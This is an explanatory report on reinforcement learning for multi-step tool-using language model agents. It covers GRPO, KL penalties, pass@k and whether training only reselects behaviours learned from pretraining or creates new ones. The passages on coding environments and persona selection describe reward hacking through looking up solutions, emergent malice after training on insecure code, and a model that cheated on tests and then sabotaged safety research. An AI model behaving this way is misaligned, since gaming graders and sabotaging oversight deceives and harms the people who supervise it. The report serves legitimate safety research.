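# Reinforcement learning in multi-step tool-use environments and behaviours rare in pretraining text

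## How reinforcement learning in multi-step environments works

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models first used it on single replies, mainly to make chat assistants respond in ways people preferred. They now also use it on long tasks, where the model runs code, queries databases or operates a web browser, and may receive a score only at the end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this agentic reinforcement learning. In this report, the term covers any training in which a language model acts over many steps, receives the result of each action, and earns reward for the outcome.

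AI safety researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning in multi-step environments does to a model. One view is that it only changes how often the model shows behaviours it had already learned from human writing. The other is that long tasks with tools reward strategies that human writing rarely records, and that training can develop those strategies. Judging between these views requires some technical background.

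### Base models and starting models

In pretraining, the developer adjusts a language model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge fixed collection of writing, much of it from the web. Zhang and colleagues describe this as behaviour cloning, or imitation of whatever the writers did. The resulting model is called a base model.

Reinforcement learning seldom starts from the base model. Developers usually first fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good replies, and often on records of successful tool use. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a post published by the research institute Epoch AI, report that laboratories also reuse successful attempts from their environments at an earlier stage called mid-training. This is a further round of text prediction on selected data. A reinforcement learning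 run's starting model is the checkpoint it begins from, which can differ greatly from the base model.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan trips with search tools. Before any training on the task, their 7-billion-parameter model met all of a trip's constraints in 0.1% of test cases. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model raised this to 19.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.8% under the best of four reward designs. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for only part of the total rise. The 0.1% figure also doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone, because the model labelled "Base" in the results was Qwen2.5-Instruct, which already followed instructions.

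### One update

The most common recipe in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a rule for choosing what to do next. For one task, the current model makes a group of $G$ separate attempts, which differ because the model samples its tokens at random. A grader gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

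$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the two successes more probable and those in the six failures less probable. The slightly altered model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

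Clipping keeps each update small. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the new parameters by the probability when the model sampled it, and gives no credit for pushing that ratio further outside a narrow range. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) initially used a range of 0.8 to 1.3. The model can still change substantially over hundreds of updates, because clipping only limits each one individually.

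If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore choose tasks by difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Golubev and colleagues dropped problems that their model never solved, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also describes filtering tasks by estimated pass rate. Partial credit relaxes this requirement, since an attempt can then score above its group's average without completing the task. The model's own attempts must still vary, because training works by making the better ones more likely.

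The original version of GRPO also has a tether. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

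The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the new model comes to favour outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model uses a strategy 1% of the time and the new model uses it 50% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6 (in natural-log units), counting only whether a model uses the strategy. If the reference model used it once in a million attempts, the divergence would be about 6.2. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the objective, so the rarer a behaviour is in the reference model, the more reward is needed to offset the penalty for making it common. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiple of 0.04, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still gives the penalty as part of standard GRPO.

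Many recent training recipes weaken or drop the penalty, which is the only term in the objective that keeps a model close to its reference model. Wu and colleagues removed it to encourage broader exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematics with tools, also omits it.

### From one answer to many steps

In a single-turn maths problem, the model receives a question, writes its reasoning and an answer, and stops. A checker then compares the answer with the correct one. The reply may run to thousands of tokens, but the model gets no feedback from the environment while writing it, so Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case of interaction.

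A multi-step episode has a world in it. At each step there is a state, such as all the files and running processes on a machine, of which the model receives only a partial observation. The model acts, the state changes, and a new observation comes back. The full record of task, reasoning, actions and observations is a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues write the goal of training as the expected sum of rewards along it,

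$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. For single replies the sum shrinks to one term. The practical difference is that the model's tenth input now depends on its first nine actions, so it spends much of training in situations of its own making. Methods built for single replies do not always survive the move. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found that small models trained on simple games often improved early and then collapsed into repeating a few stock phrases of reasoning.

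A real task from the data of Golubev and colleagues shows what an episode contains. A user of DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry, replaced a ten-row dataset with a nine-row one and reported that the library still gave its size as ten. The accepted fix adds one line. The attempt in the table is invented to fit this task and the tools that Golubev and colleagues gave their agent.

| Step | What the model writes (trained) | What the environment returns (not trained) |
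|---|---|---|
| Start | | The bug report and a shell prompt |
| 1 | A search for the faulty function | The matching lines |
| 2 | A command to open the file there | That stretch of code |
| 3 | A short script to reproduce the bug | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 4 | A command to run the script | "10", where 9 is correct |
| 5 | An edit to the library, wrongly indented | The altered file |
| 6 | A command to run the script again | An indentation error with a line number |
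| 7 | A corrected edit | The altered file |
| 8 | A command to run the script and the existing tests | "9", and a list of passing tests |
| 9 | The submit command | The episode ends |

Each entry in the middle column also includes the reasoning the model writes before its command. After the model submits its repair, the grader runs a new test that fails on the old code and passes on a correct repair. The attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty if it took too many steps.

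Golubev and colleagues use an objective that sums over the tokens of the model's actions, so the update does not train the model to predict error messages and file listings, though these still affect what it does next. Other papers are less explicit. Wang and colleagues, for example, write their objective over all the tokens of a trajectory. The reward is a single number for the whole episode. If the attempt in the table succeeds where most of its group failed, the update makes every action in it more likely, including the botched edit. Training separates useful steps from useless ones only over many attempts, some with the mistake and some without.

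### Kinds of environment

An environment consists of a task, the tools and system state the model can act on, and a grader. Most environments in use are for coding, tool use and search, or operating a computer through its screen.

In a coding environment, the state is usually a software repository inside a container, an isolated system with its own files and programs. The tasks come from open-source development. *GLM-5* (2026) describes collecting issues, which report problems, along with the pull requests that propose fixes, and turning them into runnable tasks. Golubev and colleagues started with a public collection of 21,336 such tasks from about 3,400 repositories and kept 7,249. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions, overly large changes, or tests whose results varied across 50 runs.

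Tests are an easy but imperfect way to grade a model's work. A model may look up the published solution online, or find it in later versions of the code that the environment's builders left in the repository. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. Cutting the network connection would stop models from looking up solutions online, but the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* points out that agents need the connection to install packages and fetch documentation.

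Tool-use environments replace the repository with a database and a set of functions that read or change it, such as those a shop, an airline or a customer-records system might use. In search tasks, the main tool is a search engine, and the grader checks the final answer. Language models now write many of these environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a model invent 1,000 scenarios with ten tasks each, then generate the database, sample records, tools and checking code. The checking code compares the database before and after the attempt. A second language model reads that comparison and the trajectory, then judges whether the attempt succeeded, because the generated software has faults and rigid checks would sometimes penalize the agent for them. *Agent-World* (2026) instead uses software agents to gather real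 data from the web, and reports 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

For computer use, builders make working copies of websites and office programs. Barber and Denain's example tasks include finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on an imitation Airbnb and building a pivot table in an imitation Excel. The model receives a screenshot or a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typing. The grader checks the answer or compares the finished file with a reference. One copy can be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one task.

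### Scale and cost

*Avalon-M1* (2026) has the largest published count among these projects, with one model trained on 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks. Its developers found problems in nearly all the open environments they tried, including reward hacking and incomplete task descriptions, so there is less sound training signal than the number of tasks suggests. In coding, Wu, Li and colleagues built about 32,000 container images and produced 50,733 verified trajectories (*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, 2026).

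Each attempt's sandbox needs little hardware. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) documents an open training run with 280 simultaneous attempts, each given one virtual processor, 2 GB of memory and up to thirty minutes. The model needs far more hardware. Golubev and colleagues used 128 high-end graphics processors to train and run a 72-billion-parameter model.

Prices are harder to establish because most of the trade is private. Barber and Denain gathered figures, apparently around the start of 2026, of $200 to $2,000 for a commissioned task, about $20,000 for a plain website copy and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. They also cite an estimate of $2,400 in computing cost for each task during training, which explains why a laboratory would pay extra for a good one. Synthetic generation is far cheaper. The pipeline that produced the 1,000 scenarios cost about $57 in model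 fees per 100 samples, without human checking. The best-known total comes from a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which is not a record of actual spending.

### Measuring success over repeated attempts

Because a model's attempts vary, researchers report success at more than one number of tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

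$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the probability $p$ that a single attempt succeeds is 5%, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 40% and pass@100 is above 99%. Researchers make $n$ attempts, count $c$ successes, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds, while pass@k for large $k$ shows whether it can succeed at all. A variant, PASS@(k,T), also limits the model to $T$ rounds of interaction with the environment.

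The averages over a set of problems can hide a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Golubev and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes (the starting model) | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The starting model solved 11.4% of problems on an average single try (pass@1) and 31% within ten tries (pass@10). If its chance had been 11.4% on every problem, it would have solved about 70% within ten tries, so its successes were concentrated in a minority of problems and it had little or no chance on many others. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled pass@1 and raised pass@10 by about a third. The trained model could therefore solve more problems within ten tries, but these results don't show whether the starting model could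 have solved those additional problems in a hundred or a thousand tries.

### The reselection claim and the safety inference

The reselection claim is that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model shows behaviours it had already learned from text. On this view, training shifts probability within the model's support, which is the set of outputs to which it gives non-negligible probability, and adds nothing to that set. Zhang and colleagues use a related image, an "invisible leash" on reinforcement learning in pure text.

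This claim has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first is about the starting model, and researchers can test it by sampling from that model. The second is about what the model learned from human text. It is a stronger claim, because the starting model may have learned some of its habits from fine-tuning on the recorded attempts of other trained models.

The safety inference depends on the stronger version. Much of the evidence about how language models behave, such as when they deceive, how they respond to pressure and which characters they take on, comes from chat assistants. If an agent's behaviour stays within what it learned from text, that evidence also applies to the agent. Training on a million coding tasks might make it far more competent, but researchers would still recognise its tendencies and know how to test for them.

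The inference is only that the behaviour will be familiar, and familiar behaviour can still be bad, since human writing includes fraud and sabotage. The inference also depends on how much reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a behaviour. If a behaviour appeared once in ten thousand attempts before reinforcement learning and in half of them afterwards, the model may have been capable of it all along, but ordinary testing of a chat assistant would probably have missed it.

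## The view that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours learned in pretraining

The selection view's claim about capabilities is that a trained model solves problems by methods it could already produce, only more reliably. Its claim about dispositions, which are tendencies that show across many tasks, such as honesty or attention to how one is graded, is that training picks out and sharpens a character the model learned from text. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might learn a new debugging technique while remaining the same polite assistant, or start cheating habitually without learning any new technique.

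### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known evidence on capabilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and maths problems with images. An automatic check supplied the reward. In most of the maths experiments, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B, each with a version that other researchers had trained by GRPO with no fine-tuning in between. For programming and images, the starting models had already learned from instructions or from a stronger model's solutions.

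The researchers drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem from each model and compared the models' pass@k. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, trained models scored nearly 30 points higher at first but still fell behind at higher k. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

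Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a training run of their own:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

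On problems outside the training set, the model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Not every algorithm produced this fall. In a comparison of six, Reinforce++ ended about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on both sets of problems. All six produced large gains at one attempt but at most a slight gain at 256.

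They also listed which problems each model solved, because averages could hide a trained model that solves some new problems but fails others it could solve before training. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the starting model solved 19 of them.

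Their last piece of evidence is the perplexity that the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that a model gives a text high probability. They measured it for 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. The values fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths. Two problems are little evidence for that conclusion. Perplexity also depends on an average over all tokens, so it can be low even when a solution depends on a step that the base model would almost never take. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token to which the base model gave a one-in-a-million chance raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

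Yue and colleagues suggest that training fails to add solutions because a language model can write vastly more sequences than a Go player has moves. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely, and an attempt that departs far from the model's habits is usually nonsense and earns no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model never solves the problems at the edge of its ability, so they provide no reward to learn from. Training on the solvable problems also makes the model's attempts more alike, which can eliminate its rare successes on other problems.

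Yue and colleagues found a different effect when a model imitated a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat the base model however many attempts each was given. Many agents start from a model fine-tuned on another agent's successes, so they may begin reinforcement learning with methods they did not learn in pretraining.

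All of these problems are single-turn, which Yue and colleagues give as a possible reason for their result. They suggest that an agent acting in an environment over many turns could generate new experience and learn from it. The models were also small and open, and the main training run lasted 450 steps. The study gives good evidence that, on short problems, the reinforcement learning of early 2025 mostly made existing solutions more frequent, but it leaves the multi-step case open.

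### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, including a lucky one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A model that can rule out implausible numbers would do better. The base model's gains at large k might therefore come partly from bad reasoning that happened to end on the right number.

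*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer, and that this reconciles the conflicting results of earlier studies.

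The objection is strongest for maths problems with short answers and very many attempts. It is much weaker for programming, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves cross there too. Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the successful solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. For the trained model, this was true of 23 out of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five of six hard problems, setting aside one unclear case, and from the trained model on four of six. These samples are small, but they show that luck doesn't explain all of the base model's successes.

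The capability claim could still be true even if the stricter measure removed the base model's lead entirely. A model that reasons correctly in 5% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards has improved as the selection view predicts. The claim is false only if the trained model reasons correctly through problems for which the base model never produces a sound solution in any reasonable number of attempts.

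### Amplifying one habit from pretraining

Only Alibaba knows exactly what text its Qwen models were pretrained on, so Yue and colleagues could compare a trained model with its base model but not with the pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open collections of mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of worked problems, each with solutions in a recognisable format. TinyGSM uses Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 uses code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. This let the researchers count how often each format appeared in a model's output during reinforcement learning on school word problems.

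During reinforcement learning, the models settled on one format, mostly within one pass through the training problems, and accuracy rose fastest during that switch. Training can favour a format that was less common at the start. One 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but after training it wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate.

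Reinforcement learning does not reliably select the best behaviour. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining. The new model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy than the earlier model. The larger models tended to settle on prose, even when it was their rarest format before reinforcement learning. A modest change in the pretraining data or the model's size can determine which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies, so the outcome is hard to predict even when all the candidate behaviours are known.

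Training also changed details within the dominant format. In a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, solutions increasingly followed that dataset's conventions, down to the type of quotation mark around the opening comment. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of the main run, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats and kept that share stable.

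*Echo Chamber* bears more directly than the pass@k studies on the claim that matters for safety, because it traces trained behaviour back to known text. But the experiment could detect only the formats its designers had labelled, so a new way of solving problems, if written in TinyGSM style, would have been classified as TinyGSM. Other language models wrote the worked problems, so the experiment traces behaviour to pretraining data but not to human writing.

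### Settling near the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning leaves a model comparatively close to its starting point even without a KL penalty to keep it there, and many recent training recipes omit that penalty. The model stays close because reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce someone else's answers, which may be very unlike anything it would have written.

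A short calculation shows what staying close means. Suppose a starting model $\pi_0$ solves a task with probability $p$. Many different output distributions would solve it every time. The one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model keeps the model's own successful outputs, in their original proportions, and discards the failures:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p} \ \text{ for successful } y, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log p$$

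This is pure selection, since every behaviour in $\pi^*$ was already in $\pi_0$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient methods (the family that includes GRPO) converge to KL-minimal solutions without an explicit KL penalty.

The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. They trained copies of it on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO with a simple success reward or supervised fine-tuning, and then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. At equal performance on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned copies lost a good deal. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence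 on the new task. A curve based on that distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

In the image experiment, the researchers could work out the correct labelling closest to the original model's output. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning preserves old abilities only because training on the model's own attempts tends to lead to solutions close to the original model.

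The nearest solution can still be far from the starting model. If that model succeeds half the time, the minimum divergence is about 0.7 in natural-log units. At a success rate of 1%, it is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. *RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect small changes on tasks that a model can already partly do, but on a task that only unusual behaviour can solve, even the closest successful model will behave unusually. The starting model in these experiments was also a tuned assistant, so staying close to it doesn't imply staying close to human text.

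### Counting the information

Another argument for the selection view is that reinforcement learning can teach a model less than pretraining can, because it provides less feedback. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, because the data contain the actual next token, while in a long episode of reinforcement learning it may get only a single pass or fail at the end.

One can put numbers on this. If a model passes with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

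$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when passing and failing are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a pass rate of 2%, about the lowest that some developers accept for a task, it is 0.14 bits. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at such a task and writes 50,000 tokens in each. It has written 3.2 million tokens and received about 9 bits from the grader, or one bit per 350,000 tokens. If pretraining yields just one bit per token, the same amount of text would supply 3.2 million bits. Ten million episodes scored pass or fail would supply at most ten million bits, about 1.25 megabytes, against roughly a million times as much from ten trillion tokens of pretraining.

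The same arithmetic applies to a single behaviour. Specifying a particular 20-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 332 bits of information if every token is initially equally likely. Pretraining that raises the command's probability to 0.1% supplies about 322 of those bits, and reinforcement learning that then raises it to 90% adds about ten. Those ten bits make the agent useful, but nearly all of the information came from pretraining text.

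A count of reward bits leaves out the information the model gets from its environment. When an attempt succeeds, the update makes every token of the model's actions more probable, and in a multi-step environment those actions reflect what the model has just read. Suppose an agent finds the documentation for an unfamiliar library, copies a command from it and passes the test. The update reinforces the command, so part of what the model learns comes from the documentation. Single-turn maths has no such source. The size of the reward signal therefore doesn't determine how much the model's parameters change, or in what way.

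A more important reply for safety is that some bits matter more than others. A model needs a great deal of information to know which pastry each bakery in Norway is famous for, but none of it affects whether the model is dangerous. Its goals, habits of reasoning and sense of when to stop might take very little information to specify, and might be what reinforcement learning alters. For example, it takes only one bit to choose between reporting a failure and hiding it.

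Proponents of the selection view argue that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, because people in its training text act to get what they want. When the same model has tools, such continuations become actions in pursuit of a goal, and they still follow the human pattern. This is a fair answer to the idea that goals must come from reinforcement learning. However, neither this answer nor any count of bits shows how fast reinforcement learning can change the goals that pretraining supplied. Someone can accept the whole information argument and still expect further training to make a model more single-minded about reward. Testing that expectation requires direct evidence about the model's dispositions.

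### Selecting a character

The fullest statement of the selection view for dispositions is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to represent the characters in human writing to predict it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, it has to represent what each rival wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real and fictional people, robots and chatbots. Later training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

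In its formal version, the persona selection model treats each training episode as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the model learns to give output $y$ to input $x$, then characters who would respond that way become more probable:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character}) \, P(\text{character})$$

In an invented example, a model gives 98% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The conscientious Assistant would plant a security hole in one program in a thousand, and the malicious one in a fifth of its programs. After a single example of a planted hole, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious character to 80%. This shows how training on a narrow behaviour could shift a whole personality. A character that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the selection view relies on this limit.

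That limit applies to characters, not skills. For example, no one in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so Claude must have learned it later. Marks and colleagues explain this as the model learning a new fact about the Assistant, that it knows this syntax. The claim about dispositions can therefore be true even if agents acquire abilities that no base model had, so evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new skills doesn't by itself show that it creates a new kind of agent.

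Some odd results about how training generalises fit this account well. After researchers fine-tuned a model to insert security flaws into code, it began to express a wish to harm people, even in unrelated conversations. The same examples did not have this effect when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, at one point giving the number of American states as 38. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes a case closer to agentic training, in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

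In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. Marks replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them opened a file's permissions to everyone without being asked. The reader found the bird names harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems right, because Marks and colleagues use the theory to explain findings that were already known, although the general idea is older. The results still favour an account in terms of characters over one in which each behaviour changes separately.

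That complaint applies less to evidence from inside the models. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Methods for finding features in a base model usually still work on the same model after later training, which suggests that it keeps using much the same concepts. Miles Wang and co-authors found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning made the model broadly malicious. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and adjusting it increased or reduced the malicious behaviour. Lu and co-authors found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and found it in the base versions too.

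Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise features from pretraining more easily than features that arise later, in which case current methods would overstate the continuity. Some new features do appear after post-training. In one analysis, they made up less than 1% of the total, and many related to refusals or the format of the conversation. This small share may still be important, for the same reason that a few bits can matter.

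If the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour would come from traits that people already know how to describe, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. That would help developers a great deal, because they could use the many examples of these traits in human writing to look for signs of them inside a model.

### How much the persona account leaves out

Marks and colleagues discuss at length whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the trained model is like a computer's operating system. It has no goals of its own, and every goal in its output belongs to a character it is running. At the other end, the model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that has become a popular image for language models. On this view, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long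 as this serves them.

They call an intermediate possibility a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention even though none of its characters had that goal. In a similar example about deception, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training then rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads people, but an auditor would find no dishonest character.

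They offer two reasons to expect that characters explain most of an assistant's behaviour. First, if post-training adds little capability, it is unlikely to add a new source of goals. They regard the evidence that post-training adds little as mixed. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, a model that can already simulate goal-directed people has a way of acting towards goals, and training is more likely to adapt that than to build a separate one.

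The argument from economy depends on what the training rewards. Marks and colleagues note that nearly all post-training consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, and rewards things that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly say. The software-repair episode described earlier fits this only loosely. It opens with a person's bug report, but the model then exchanges commands and output with a machine, and its reward depends on a test. A skilled human programmer could behave in the same way, so the episode is still compatible with the persona account. The account would be harder to apply to a task on which no human-like character does well. Marks and colleagues give the examples of handling data from industrial sensors and running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

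An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest version of the operating-system picture. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model tends to favour and one it tends to avoid. A pure text predictor, asked only to continue the user's text, should treat the two sides of the coin alike. Claude assigned a probability of 88% to the side that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other, while its base model stayed near 50% across many such prompts. Post-training had therefore affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the model writes, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which.

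They expect the case for the persona account to weaken in one respect as training grows, because reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human example, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random play. Much more post-training would give a language model more opportunity to develop such behaviour. However, they report that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that the persona account didn't seem to become a worse guide to how models behave. They present this only as an impression from people who work with the models daily. They find it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it has been, but also that it will become much less so.

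Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, raised a further possibility in the comments on *the persona selection model*, in which training for long tasks comes to use more computing power than pretraining did. Habits that help the Assistant succeed gradually turn into goals, until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. The Assistant itself changes, without an alien agent appearing behind it. Marks compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but now look very different. A character first selected from human writing could likewise change, through many small updates, into one that human writing doesn't describe.

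## The view that multi-step environments reward behaviour human text seldom shows

Kokotajlo's scenario requires something to push an agent away from its human origins, and on the opposing view, multi-step environments do this. Human writing contains few complete records of long tasks, so imitation teaches a model little about how to carry them out. Once the model acts for itself, it reaches situations that no writer described, and there reward shapes its behaviour more than imitation does. The reward also depends on things that human authors never dealt with, such as an automatic grader that scores millions of attempts. Over many updates, the behaviour that earns reward under these conditions could become very different from anything in the pretraining text.

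### Missing records of how work gets done

Published proofs and merged code changes leave out the failed attempts that came before them, such as a search through the wrong file. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed representation of the thinking behind it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project that trains coding agents on reconstructed development histories, makes the same point about pull requests. Their history shows which files changed, but not how the programmer found those files, what they read before editing, or how test results led to revisions.

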